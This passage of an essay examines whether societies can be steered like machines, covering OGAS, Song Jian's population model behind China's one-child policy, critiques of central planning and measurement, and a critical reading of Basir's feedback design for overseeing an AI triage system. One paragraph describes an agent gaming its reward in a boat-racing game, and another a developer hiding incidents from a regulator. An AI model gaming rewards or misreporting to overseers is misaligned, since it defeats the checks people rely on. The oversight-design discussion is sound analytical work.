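Glushkov put his case to the Politburo, the party's highest body, on 1 October 1970. The usual account is that his plan would cost at least 100 billion roubles and save five times the investment over 15 years. Some versions of Glushkov's recollections instead give about 20 billion as the cost and 100 billion as the expected return, so the 100 billion figure shows only the plan's rough scale.

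The Politburo did not give him the money. Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation* reports Peters's finding that the meeting "neither fully rejected nor approved" the project, which is more precise than the many accounts that say the Politburo denied the request. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier, were absent, although New East Digital Archive notes that they had promised their backing. The next party congress endorsed the expansion of local management systems without the national network that would have connected them.

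Factories did go on to install computers. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation* mentions that some local centres benefited from linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. But the systems could not exchange data, and by the 1980s OGAS had broken up into a patchwork of factory systems, each with its own feedback loop and none covering the whole economy.

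#### Why did it fail?

In an interview with Gizmodo, Peters blames the ministries, whose officials refused to share knowledge and power with one another. He says that Soviet scientists had the technical talent and that neither censorship nor the state's hierarchy prevented a network. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw OGAS as a threat to his ministry, and TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* adds that the statistical administration and the state planning committee feared losing influence. Peters contrasts this with the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which American researchers built with state funding and a good deal of cooperation.

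In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, conducted by Stephen Hutchings, Peters describes the Soviet state as a hierarchy in principle and a "heterarchy" in practice. A heterarchy has several competing chains of command with no settled order between them. A factory director might answer to a ministry, the planning committee and the local party, each with its own demands and its own reasons to want good news. If this is right, the Soviet Union, which critics of central control cite most often as a warning, had a much weaker centre than its organisation chart showed.

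In his review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, the historian of science Loren Graham (2017) admires the research but doubts that the outcome could have been different. Peters treats OGAS as a path the Soviet Union might have taken, but Graham thinks institutional rivalry was inherent in the Soviet system. He argues that people in a socialist society compete for prestige and influence through their institutions, as people in a capitalist one compete for money, so a plan that required all those institutions to cooperate could never have worked. He admits that nobody can settle a dispute about what might have happened.

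Equipment may have mattered more than Peters allows. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a count of 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union in January 1970, against 62,500 in the United States and 24,000 in Western Europe. Glushkov's 20,000 local centres would have needed almost four times as many computers as the country had. He had decades to build them, but Soviet factories made only about 350 of their most advanced machine, the BESM-6, in 20 years.

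Some economists also thought the money would do more good elsewhere. Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026) quotes one who compared the computer centres to the pyramids and claimed that building the pyramids had helped turn Egypt into a desert. Some reformers who wanted a larger role for markets opposed OGAS because it would have strengthened central control. There is good evidence that the ministries obstructed the project, but with so few computers and such a large bill, it would have been in difficulty even with their support.

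### China: Song Jian and the one-child policy

The Chinese case grew out of missile research. Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, published a textbook called *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954, while American officials suspected him of communism and would not let him leave the country. The book developed the parts of Wiener's cybernetics that engineers could use to design guidance systems, such as methods for keeping a missile on course when its instruments are noisy or its properties change in flight. Qian moved to China in 1955, led its missile programme and became a science adviser to Mao Zedong. By the late 1970s he was arguing that similar methods could help manage society.

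Song Jian, a Soviet-trained specialist in missile control, was Qian's protégé. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), which reproduces a review from the magazine *Science*, says Qian's support helped Song get an influential post. After Mao's death in 1976, China's new leaders wanted rapid growth in income per person. Defence scientists were looking for civilian uses for their skills, and Song chose to apply his to population.

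#### How the model worked

A population looks rather like a missile to a control engineer. It has momentum, because the girls born this year will have children in 20 or 30 years, so anyone who wants to change its course has to act long before the result appears.

Song's model follows people of each age from year to year. Everyone who survives grows a year older, and the number of births in a year depends on how many women there are at each age:

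births = β × the sum, over all ages, of (women of that age × share of childbearing at that age)

Here β is the average number of children a woman has in her life. Suppose there are 10 million women at each age from 20 to 29, and each woman has a tenth of her children in each of those ten years. If β is 3, they will have 30 million babies a year, and if β is 1, they will have 10 million. In the simplest version of the model, death rates, the ages at which women have children and the proportion of girls among the babies all stay constant, so a government can adjust only β.

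The data were poor because China had not held a census since 1964. The projections also held β constant for about a century. At three children per woman, Song's group calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. At 2.3, their estimate for 1978, it would have more than 2 billion. These totals follow from the assumptions. Three children per woman is about 1.43 times the 2.1 needed to replace the parents. Over 100 years, or about 3.7 generations, that multiplies a population by about 3.8, which would turn China's 980 million into 3.7 billion. China's unusually young population accounts for much of the rest. But there was no good reason to expect hundreds of millions of couples to make the same choice for a century as their circumstances changed.

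The group also used assumptions about food, resources and living standards to calculate an ideal population of 650 to 700 million within a century, about two thirds of the population at the time. Nearly every couple would have to stop at one child to get close to it. Song had therefore supplied both the reference value and the means of reaching it, whereas an engineer who designs an autopilot doesn't normally choose the destination. The ideal population depended partly on a judgement about how people ought to live, but the calculation made it look like a measurement. The leadership adopted a less extreme target for 2000 of under 1.2 billion people.

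#### What the state did

On 25 September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter asking members of the party and its youth league to have only one child. Officials soon enforced the rule on most of the population. They already had birth-planning staff in villages and workplaces, who kept records of married women, issued permits for births, fined families and pressed women to accept contraceptive devices, sterilisation or abortion. In 1983 alone, the government recorded more than 20 million sterilisations and more than 14 million abortions, and many of the women had no real choice.

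Unlike missiles, families reacted to the attempt to control them, in ways that the model left out. Many parents wanted a son, especially in the countryside, where sons supported their parents in old age. Some hid their daughters from officials or abandoned them. When ultrasound scans became widely available, many couples aborted female fetuses, and by the 2000s there were almost 120 boys for every 100 girls among recorded births, compared with a normal 105 or 106. The proportion of girls was constant in the model, but the policy based on the model helped to change it.

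China's leadership partly corrected its course. In response to resistance in the villages, it relaxed the one-child policy in 1984 so that many rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second. But it kept the overall policy until the end of 2015. Marketplace (2010) reported that, 30 years after the policy began, officials still said it had worked and would continue for several more years. By then, many couples did not want two children. The government also missed its population target, as the 2000 census counted nearly 1.27 billion people.

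#### How much was Song's doing?

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has made the strongest case for Song's importance. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she traces the policy's central ideas to Western science, disputing the common American view that it was simply the product of a repressive communist regime. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists and businesspeople, had sponsored computer models that predicted the world would reach limits to growth. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song modified that work "boldly and arbitrarily" between 1978 and 1980 and used it to persuade leaders that one child for all was the scientific solution. His prestige as a missile scientist and the defence establishment's resources gave him advantages over social scientists.

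He had rivals, and Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child* has separate chapters on three approaches to population: Marxian statistics, cybernetics and Marxian humanism. Liang Zhongtang, a humanist, wanted couples to have two children several years apart and warned that a stricter rule would harm peasants. Greenhalgh's publisher, the University of California Press, says a few aerospace engineers "hijacked" policymaking and treated people like missiles.

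"Hijacked" may overstate the engineers' influence. Scholars who attach less weight to Song note that senior officials were already promoting one-child families in 1979, before the press published his projections early in 1980. In their view, his figures strengthened a decision the leadership was already close to making. Birth planning also had a much longer history. Tyrene White's *China's Longest Campaign*, covered in Tamara Jacka's review *Population Governance in the PRC*, follows it from 1949 to 2005 and treats the one-child rule as one stage in a long effort to plan births as the state planned grain and steel. The two views are partly compatible. Party leaders could have wanted fewer births without Song, but his projections made it easier to demand one child instead of two and harder for anyone without a computer to object.

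They also made the problem look worse than it was. The state had been urging couples since the early 1970s to marry later, wait longer between children and have fewer of them. Law & Liberty reports that the birth rate and the population growth rate both roughly halved between 1971 and 1978. It attributes this to propaganda more than coercion, which probably understates how hard local officials pressed women even then. Most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child policy. Fertility stayed above two children per woman throughout the 1980s, despite the sterilisation campaign, and later declines coincided with rising incomes, schooling and migration to the cities. A government using feedback would have noticed how quickly births were falling and asked whether it needed a harsher measure. The leadership instead used feedforward, basing its policy on a hundred-year forecast, and families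 suffered for the forecast's errors.

### What stopped each project

Power struggles ended the Chilean and Soviet projects, and safeguards in the designs had little to do with either outcome. Chile had opposition newspapers, a congress and elections, which critics used to attack the government, but the armed forces ended all three along with Cybersyn. In the Soviet Union, the ministries that would have supplied the data refused to give up control of it, which kept the party's leaders from gaining a powerful tool. But the ministries were protecting their own authority, and would probably have blocked a network that served the public just as firmly.

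Glushkov needed thousands of computers and the cooperation of rival ministries, and Beer's engineers had to model factories one at a time. For the one-child policy, Song needed only a few calculations, because the state already had staff in the villages who could enforce a limit on births. The policy had the simplest information system of the three projects and did by far the most harm. The size of a control scheme's sensor network is therefore a worse guide to its danger than the powers of whoever acts on the readings and the ability of the people affected to refuse. Villagers had no election or independent court through which to contest the rule. They won the concessions of 1984 by resisting officials, but the remaining restrictions lasted another three decades.

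Chile came under authoritarian rule in 1973, but cybernetics played no part in that. The generals found Cybersyn's network intact, asked Espejo and others to explain it, and then destroyed the operations room.

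## Can a society be controlled like a machine?

The designers of Cybersyn, OGAS and the one-child policy all assumed, to varying degrees, that methods for steering a machine could also steer an economy or a population. Some founders of cybernetics encouraged this assumption. Mueller notes that Ashby expected to find parallels between machine, brain and society. Wiener wrote in 1964 that the science of control applied to sociology and economics, although he complained that economists were still using the mathematics of 1850. Mueller thinks it matters a great deal whether they were right, because scientific understanding of a process usually gives people the power to control it. Anyone with a true science of social control could therefore engineer society, which means controlling the people in it.

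### Whose goal would it serve?

Mueller accepts that an organisation, such as a company, resembles a thermostat or other machine in having more or less one goal. He argues that a society is different because it consists of many people and organisations that want different things, and its order emerges as they cooperate, compete and quarrel. He therefore rejects the inventor Buckminster Fuller's picture of humanity as a spaceship with a pilot.

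The Technocracy movement, which had hundreds of thousands of members in the United States and Canada in the 1930s and 1940s, wanted engineers to run society in place of politicians and markets. When its members came across cybernetics in the 1950s, they looked forward to an automatic mechanism that would make every political and economic decision. In *The Road to a Social Cybernetics*, Mueller (2026) expects people to keep asking for the next 20 or 30 years whether society is a machine, as organisations automate more of their work with AI.

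Even a government that wanted to follow the majority might find that the majority has no consistent goal. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose voters must choose between pausing AI development, licensing it and leaving it free. A third of them prefer a pause, then licensing, then freedom. Another third prefer licensing, then freedom, then a pause. The rest prefer freedom, then a pause, then licensing. Two thirds of voters therefore prefer a pause to licensing, two thirds prefer licensing to freedom, and two thirds prefer freedom to a pause. Whichever policy the government adopts, most voters would rather have one of the others. If officials hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, they can get any of the three results by choosing which two options to put to the first vote.

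Mueller treats Wiener as an ally. He quotes Wiener's protest against hierarchies in which "all orders come from above, and none return", and infers that Wiener must have sensed that people under control should have some control in return. This reading is generous, because Wiener says in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that he has been studying messages as a means of controlling both machinery and society, and that he sees no essential difference between giving an order to a machine and giving one to a person.

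Wiener's example of good practice is the control room of the Panama Canal, where instruments show the lock master whether the towing locomotives have carried out his orders. Without these instruments, he might send a battleship into the gates. Wiener wants the same two-way communication in governments, universities and companies, because top officials may otherwise base their policies on a complete misunderstanding of facts that their subordinates know. But the canal's instruments only show whether orders were carried out, and a government could likewise collect excellent reports from its citizens and still set every goal itself.

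A defender of control could answer that a feedback loop needn't serve everything a society wants. Chin and colleagues define a goal as one or more desired states of the world, so a goal can be a limit that rules out a few states and leaves people to choose among the rest. People who disagree about nearly everything can agree that nobody should poison the reservoir, and a yes-or-no vote on a single limit can't produce a cycle like the one in the vote on three policies.

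Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, instead treats global society as a living system in which the market distributes control among all its members. If he is right, a society can regulate itself without a central controller. But this doesn't help anyone who wants to control society centrally, and nobody chose the goals that a market ends up serving.

The reply based on limits fits AI policy better, because many AI policy proposals are limits. But limits can also harm particular people. China's one-child policy set a single numerical limit that determined how millions of families would live. Mueller's objection is strongest against a government that wants to steer society toward a chosen goal. It applies much less to a government that only wants to avoid a few disasters, provided that people can dispute where the limits lie.

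### What can the centre know?

Even with an agreed goal, a central controller would need information that nobody can send it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that this information is spread among millions of people, who each hold a few of the facts, many of them about one place at one time. A shipping agent, for example, knows which vessel is about to leave half empty. By the time a ministry received this knowledge as a statistic, the ship would have sailed, and the statistic would have lumped it together with ships of other sizes bound for other ports. Hayek thought economists had misdescribed the problem of planning by assuming that the planner already had all the facts about resources and preferences and only had to calculate the best use of the resources.

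People also have knowledge that they can use but can't put into words, which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. A fitter may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to explain how they can tell.

Hayek thought prices avoided this problem. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has been lost. Firms that use tin don't need to know which. They see the price rise and use less, and other firms start to produce substitutes. In control terms, the price system consists of many small feedback loops with no central controller.

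The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), described how states simplify the world so that officials can understand it. He called this legibility. States gave people permanent surnames, standardised weights and mapped landholdings, partly to collect taxes and conscript soldiers. German foresters of the 18th and 19th centuries wanted to predict how much timber a forest would yield, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-aged Norway spruce. The first crop did very well because the trees drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Later crops declined, by 20 to 30% in one estimate that Scott quotes, and peasants lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that the foresters had never counted.

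Scott didn't think legibility was bad in itself, since a state needs it to run a vaccination campaign. He thought the worst disasters happened when legibility was combined with great confidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist. China had all of these in 1980.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had sketched a reply to the case against planning as early as 1936. A planning board could guess a price for steel, raise it if factories ordered 1,200 tonnes and the mills offered only 900, and keep adjusting it until orders matched supply. The board would not need to know anything about a particular factory. Lange kept ordinary markets for consumer goods and labour, although Mueller presents his scheme as a plan to replace markets. By the time he wrote *The Computer and the Market* in 1967, Lange thought this trial and error was out of date, because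 a computer could solve the supply and demand equations in less than a second.

Lange was right that computers could handle the arithmetic. One high-end AI chip can now do in about ten seconds all the calculations that Glushkov thought the Soviet economy needed each year. But Hayek questioned where planners would get the numbers for the equations, and a faster chip doesn't provide them.

Modern AI gives Lange an answer to part of this complaint, because some tacit knowledge can now be passed to a central planner. Cybersyn's engineers had to reduce each factory to a few daily figures, whereas a language model can read the maintenance notes, emails and customer complaints. A neural network trained on recordings of machinery can recognise a failing bearing even if no engineer can state the rule for doing so.

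AI helps much less with knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Many people don't know what they would pay for a faster train until somebody offers them one. AI also doesn't make people willing to share their secrets, which was the obstacle in the Soviet ministries. Firms under the plan would have AI too, and could use it to change products and suppliers more quickly, giving the planner more to keep up with. AI probably lets a central office manage a larger organisation well than it could have in 1970, but it is much less clear that the office could manage a whole economy.

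A central body's ignorance limits how well it can govern, but does little to limit its power. Neff (2025) argues in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that AI inherently tends to centralise control, and points out that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. These companies can have a hold over an economy without understanding it. Dissidents can also take little comfort from Hayek's argument, because a secret police force needs far less knowledge to find them than a ministry needs to run steel mills.

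### How do people respond to measurement?

Unlike a room with a thermometer in it, people often behave differently when someone starts to measure them. The Dominican friar Père Dubarle saw this difficulty in 1948, in a review of *Cybernetics* that Wiener later quoted at length. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production and markets and work out the best decisions for the state. He compared government to a game whose rules are incomplete and keep changing as the players react to each result. He thought the opinion polls on that year's American election showed well what could go wrong.

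Dubarle concluded that predictions about society could become stable in only two ways. Either most people are too ignorant to resist someone skilled at exploiting them, or they agree to leave their decisions to a few people with arbitrary privileges. If he was right, a government that wants its model of society to stay accurate has a motive to keep the public ignorant or obedient.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point about monetary policy in 1975. Statistical relationships between interest rates and the money supply had looked reliable, but they broke down when officials tried to use them for control. Goodhart's law generalises this to any statistical regularity used for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

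The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more officials rely on an indicator, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity they want to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching scheme in Texarkana. Its contractors earned more if pupils' test scores improved, so they taught pupils the answers to questions on the test.

Both laws could apply to the imaginary AI incident regulator, with its limit of ten reports a month. Suppose a developer has 20 serious incidents a month and reports 14 of them (70%). To avoid suspension, it moves some engineers from repairing faults to arguing about whether each event was "serious". With fewer repairs, incidents rise to 25, but the developer reports only nine of them (36%). The agency sees reports fall by more than a third and concludes that its rule has worked, although serious incidents have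 risen by a quarter.

Regulators can use fines to deter deception. If hiding an incident saves the developer £200,000 and random audits uncover one hidden incident in ten, a fine of more than £2 million for each one uncovered means that hiding incidents loses money on average. The agency could also use several indicators that are hard to fake at the same time. It may welcome some reactions to measurement, such as a restaurant cleaning its kitchen because inspectors publish hygiene ratings.

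Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are therefore reasons to design measurements carefully, not to abandon them. Audits can help, but each one gives the agency a closer view of what it regulates. Few people would mind if auditors read a company's incident files, but auditing the public in the same way would mean random checks on what people say and do in private, with large fines for concealment.

### Can feedback be a form of domination?

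A control scheme with a popular goal, good information and honest measurements would answer most of these complaints, but some critics would find it more alarming. Wiener feared that a group of people would use machines like Dubarle's governing machine to increase their control over everyone else, or that politicians would adopt techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had conceived them. He thought Dubarle's machine was far too crude to take over by itself. In his view, people had so far been safe from domination by machines because the machines couldn't account for the vast range of things that might happen in human life. AI has since weakened that protection. By the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener already thought the social dangers had "risen well above the horizon".

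Wiener also attacked people who valued efficiency so highly that they wanted to give everyone a fixed function. He thought a human society modelled on an ant colony, in which soldiers are always soldiers and workers always workers, would be a fascist state, and an inefficient one. People can learn far more than ants, so fixing their roles wastes most of what they could do. It also leaves society with fewer ways to adapt, or less variety in Ashby's terms.

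Wiener saw this danger outside dictatorships too. He accused American conservatives of copying Soviet methods and described the FBI as a political censor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Isn’t Cybernetics?* (2026) recounts that he compared the Communist Party with the Catholic Church in a chapter that his publisher cut after the first edition. He argued that once a church takes on some of the state's functions and offers people careers, it has to take its own survival very seriously, and can then easily become totalitarian. The comparison is harsh, but an AI safety agency would also offer careers and serve a cause.

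In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued that power was moving out of the enclosed institutions, such as schools, factories and prisons, that Michel Foucault had described as disciplining the people inside them. In a society of control, Deleuze wrote, people move about freely but are continuously adjusted through pay that varies with performance, training that never ends and passwords that control access. He borrowed from his collaborator Félix Guattari the image of a city where residents open barriers between neighbourhoods with an electronic card that doesn't work on some days or at some hours. Deleuze thought the barrier mattered less than the computer tracking everyone's location. Such tracking no longer requires a card. Neff notes that British police have used live facial recognition to scan people at a Beyoncé concert and a Formula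 One race.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a friendlier version of government by feedback, which he called algorithmic regulation. He wanted governments to work more like a spam filter, with a clear aim, constant measurement and rules that adjust to the results. The writer Evgeny Morozov replied in *The Rise of Data and the Death of Politics* (2014) that such a government would manage the effects of problems while neglecting their causes. For example, Italy had a tool that compared people's spending with their declared income to find likely tax cheats. It might catch a plumber with an expensive car, but it was useless against rich families who moved their money offshore or lobbied for exemptions, and it could work exactly as designed without anyone asking who ought to pay tax.

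The German media theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff published a history of the criticism of cybernetics in 2026. In an interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, she says that cybernetics creates systems that are passed off as technological alternatives to politics. One of her examples is nudging, in which officials present choices in a way that makes people more likely to pick the option the officials prefer. Governments adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis, and she thinks it helped them ignore the causes.

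She also doubts that decentralised feedback is safe. In her account, Elon Musk uses the social network X as a fairly centralised channel for propaganda, but the messages spread through feedback among its users. She considers this mixture of central and decentralised control essential to what she calls "cybernetic authoritarianism".

Her criticism applies better to nudges and income meters than to feedback in general. Elections are also a feedback mechanism, and they are intensely political. Nudges and income meters give people no way to reject the goal. Similarly, chatbot users can press thumbs-down to tell the company they dislike an answer, but they can't use the button to ask why the company keeps a record of their questions.

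#### Putting the observer inside the system

Cyberneticians had a reply to the charge that they looked down on society from outside. An essay from a Walker Art Center exhibition catalogue describes cybernetics as framing the world in terms of systems and their goals. Second-order cybernetics also includes the people who do the framing. The anthropologist Margaret Mead suggested in 1968 that cyberneticians should apply their theories to their own organisations, and the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who edited her text, gave the approach its name. Nosthoff points out that the philosopher Hans Jonas had made a similar criticism in 1953, arguing that if the mind were only signals, a cybernetician couldn't explain how he had reached that conclusion by thinking.

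An AI regulator that took second-order cybernetics seriously would treat itself as part of the system it was studying. It would publish how often courts had overturned its decisions, and ask whether its definition of a "serious" incident had changed what developers reported. It might also find that its inspectors hoped to work for the companies they inspected.

Nosthoff finds this inadequate because second-order cybernetics starts from the system and always returns to it. She thinks ethics has to start with people whom the system can't fully know. The agency could, for instance, review itself every year without ever considering whether it should exist. Her objection seems right, and it is a good reason to have courts and legislatures outside the agency. But an agency that examined its own effects would still be better than one that assumed it had none.

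Beer went further, claiming that good feedback could make people freer. In *Designing Freedom* (1974), he argued that institutions facing more variety than they can handle tend to suppress it by making people fit standard procedures. With better information, they could respond to people's differences instead. Nosthoff, a critic of cybernetics, grants that Beer rarely lost sight of his political purpose in Chile, and still sees some potential in his approach.

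A glucose monitor supports Beer's claim but also shows its limits. A woman with diabetes can eat, exercise and travel more freely when she can read her own blood sugar. If an insurer receives the same readings and raises her premium whenever she eats cake, the monitor restricts her. Whether feedback enlarges her freedom depends on who receives the readings, what they can do with them and whether she can switch the monitor off.

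### Models, firms and the public

The lack of a common goal and the danger of domination are mainly objections to controlling people. Unless AI models turn out to have interests of their own, a developer who restricts one doesn't override its wishes or take away its freedom. Hayek's argument also has less force against controlling AI models. Nobody can tell everything a model has learned by reading its weights, but its developer can copy it, test it a million times and restore an earlier version, which no planner could do with a steel industry.

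Goodhart's law, however, applies fully to models. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It scored about 20% more than human players on average and never finished the race.

A firm has people in it, but it also has a definite objective, and legislators can set limits for an AI developer as they do for an airline. The developer's engineers know much more about its models than any inspector does, which is a reason to let them choose how to meet the limits. Campbell's law is a serious problem because a large company can hire lawyers and statisticians to improve its figures. Domination is less of a worry when the company can challenge an order in court and has more power over its users than they have over it. Its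 employees deserve more protection than the company does, since an audit that searches their private messages controls them as well as the firm.

All the objections apply to controlling the public. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery. By that standard, citizens who use their laws to restrain AI companies are closer to controlling themselves, while a company or state that uses AI to manage citizens is controlling others.

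A scheme can shift from the first kind of control towards the second when people react to being measured. An agency can enforce limits on a developer's test results without learning anything about the developer's users. But if it also penalises suspicious questions, some users will disguise theirs, and the agency will then want to know who those users are and what else they have asked.

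## How would a control loop govern an AI system in use?

Some designs for governing AI by feedback start from a system already in use and treat its users as part of the controlled process. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) sets out one of the more detailed designs. Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo, argues that nobody can judge a system by testing the model alone, because its outputs influence people's decisions, and those decisions change the data it receives later. The loop therefore has to cover the model, its users and the institution they work for.

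### Six layers in an emergency department

Basir's most developed example is an AI system for triage, in which emergency staff decide which patients to see first. He divides its governance into six layers.

The bottom layer, value grounding, turns values into limits that a computer can check. For fairness, Basir limits how far the false-negative rate may differ between groups of patients. In triage, this rate could be the share of urgent patients whom the system ranks as non-urgent. If the system misses 6% of urgent men and 10% of urgent women, the gap is four percentage points, which breaks a limit of three. The hospital could close the gap by missing more men, so it would also need a limit on the overall miss rate.

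Impact modelling then examines how the system could affect the people around it. For instance, staff under pressure may rely on it too heavily, and it may perform poorly on symptoms that were rare in its training data. Design-time safeguards build the limits into the software. One is an uncertainty gate, which releases a recommendation when the model is confident and otherwise refers the case to a person.

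The fourth layer, behavioural feedback, watches the staff. It records how often they accept a recommendation, override it or hesitate, and Basir models their reliance on the system as

reliance = α × the system's stated confidence + β × clarity of its explanations + γ × influence of the interface

where the hospital estimates α, β and γ from data. If reliance gets too high or rises too fast, the software intervenes, perhaps by asking for an extra confirmation. The formula hides an awkward possibility. If β is positive, clearer explanations make staff rely on the system more, so an improvement in the explanations could set off the alarm for over-reliance.

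Above this, continuous auditing compares the system's results with the limits and can prompt anything from more human review to a return to an earlier model. In the top layer, governance, a board and several officers set the limits and authorise the larger interventions. The layers work at different speeds. The software can block a recommendation at once, but an order to retrain the model has to wait for the board.

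### The state and the permitted region

Basir describes the whole arrangement with two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

Here x is the state of the system, including the model version, the interface settings and the staff's habits. The intervention is u, and w stands for disturbances, such as a change in the mix of patients. Nobody can see x directly. Auditors see only y, measurements that depend on x but contain errors, v, from noise, biased samples and late reports. A decision rule determines each intervention from the measurements so far, and the board sets the rule's thresholds.

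Four metrics define the region in which the system may operate. Basir gives sample limits for each:

| Metric | What it measures | Sample limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness drift | Change in the model's predictions for each group since a baseline date | At most 0.05 |
| Autonomy | Share of decisions that people meaningfully review or can contest | At least 0.8 |
| Cognitive burden | Time spent switching tasks and reading explanations, plus a workload questionnaire | No higher than at the start |
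| Explanation clarity | How well users understand the explanations | At least 4 out of 5 |

The fairness metric is flawed because it measures change since the baseline. A system that was unfair on its first day and stayed equally unfair would have a drift of zero, while correcting the unfairness would count as drift. The limit on false negatives would catch the original problem, but it is not one of the four limits that define the permitted region.

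When a metric crosses its limit, the controller looks for the smallest correction that would bring the system back:

minimise ‖Δu‖² (weighted by cost), such that x(t+1) is in the permitted region

Δu is the change in the intervention, and the controller may choose only actions the board has approved. The cost weights reflect lost throughput, extra work for staff and delays. Basir wants corrections to be proportionate, so that a small breach doesn't lead to a shutdown. But to solve the optimisation problem, the hospital would need to know f, which describes how its staff, patients and software respond to each intervention. Basir leaves f unspecified and calls the optimisation illustrative.

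### When the autonomy score falls

In the triage example the autonomy score must be at least 0.8. Basir calculates it as

autonomy = 1 − (decisions made by automation alone ÷ all decisions)

Suppose the emergency department makes 1,000 triage decisions in a week and 250 of them lack meaningful human review. The score is 1 − 250/1,000 = 0.75, so the hospital has to intervene. In Basir's version, fairness drift has also crossed its limit. The board authorises a partial return to the previous model, sends more uncertain cases to staff, and orders retraining with extra data on the patients the system serves worst.

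Staff would have to review at least 50 more decisions a week to repair the autonomy score alone. Suppose a careful review takes four minutes and a click on "approve" takes ten seconds. Fifty careful reviews would take 200 minutes of staff time, and fifty clicks would take a little over eight. If both count as reviews, both raise the score to 0.8, and a search for the correction that takes the least staff time will select the clicks. Suppose also that the system ranked ten of those 50 patients too low. A nurse who read the notes might notice eight of them, while one who clicked through might notice one. The score would be the same either way, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

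Basir's definition requires the review to be "meaningful", so a click alone shouldn't count, but someone has to measure whether a review is meaningful. His interface would flag staff who repeatedly accept recommendations without review, which would catch the most obvious cases. A nurse who knew about the check could evade it by waiting 30 seconds before approving and occasionally overriding a harmless recommendation. A better test might be to give staff simulated patients whom the system has deliberately misranked and count how many they catch, although people are probably more alert during a test than during a night shift.

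Basir also defines the autonomy score as one minus the share of users' actions that are forced or irreversible. If nurses could have reversed all 250 unreviewed decisions but never looked at them, this version could give a perfect 1.0 where the other gives 0.75, because it measures whether people could have objected, while the other is closer to measuring whether anybody looked. A hospital that could choose between the formulas after seeing the figures could pick the one with the higher score.

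The limits can also conflict. Two hundred more minutes of careful review would add to the burden on staff, which is also limited. On a busy night there may be no approved intervention that satisfies both limits, and then the search for the smallest correction has no solution. Somebody would have to decide whether to relax a limit, take on more staff or switch the system off.

### Who decides, and who is watched?

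In Basir's design, the governance board makes that decision. It approves the constraints, reviews the audits, authorises retraining or rollback and decides how much risk is acceptable. A stakeholder council, which represents the people affected, reports harms and advises on values but has no vote or veto. An officer for redress handles appeals against particular decisions. A patient could therefore contest her own ranking, but she would need some other route to challenge the 0.8 limit. Basir doesn't specify who appoints the board or who can dismiss it.

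The rule for updating constraints is stranger:

C(t+1) = C(t) ∪ {new or revised constraints}

The symbol ∪ means that the new set contains everything in the old one. Suppose that in a flu epidemic the board lowers the minimum autonomy score from 0.8 to 0.7. As written, the rule keeps both constraints, so the system still has to meet the stricter one. The board can tighten a limit but never loosen it, and each added constraint makes it more likely that nothing will satisfy them all. Basir probably didn't intend this, since he refers elsewhere to recalibrating thresholds. The formula is easy to fix, but fixing it raises the political question of whether the board should be able to loosen limits. A rule that only tightens protects patients from a board under pressure to cut costs, but it also makes overly strict limits permanent. If the board can loosen limits, patients have to trust it to do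 so for good reasons.

The loop also monitors the staff. Basir wants to protect their judgement, and his interface is supposed to detect attempts to manipulate them. But it does this by collecting a detailed record of how each of them works, and it responds by making some choices slower than others. His safeguards include privacy protection but no rule about whether a manager could use the record to discipline a nurse. His model also lists "user adaptation" as a disturbance, alongside attacks and shifts in the data. If nurses discovered that the system misjudged elderly patients and began to ignore it for those patients, their response would count as a disturbance even though they were right.

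The board sets the goals, receives the data and can enforce the result, which makes this a small case of centralised control. This is close to ordinary management in a hospital, which has courts and health regulators outside it. Basir applies the same design to a government system that decides who gets housing and benefits. People subject to that system may have no alternative to it, and a board that answered to the ministry running the system would be a weak check on it.

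### What has anyone shown to work?

Basir's three case studies describe how the six layers would apply to triage, self-driving vehicles that coordinate with one another, and the benefits system. None reports a working system, a measurement or a comparison with other methods of oversight, and Basir leaves building and evaluating the stack to future work. He warns that without trained auditors and clear procedures, even a well-instrumented system could end in "symbolic compliance".

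Basir doesn't claim that the loop will keep a system inside the permitted region. Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will do this if they know the equations of motion and the largest possible disturbance, but Basir has neither. His formula also starts mitigation only once a metric has crossed its limit, when some patients may already have waited too long. A rollback restores the previous model, settings and policies, but it doesn't undo the habits that staff have acquired in the meantime.

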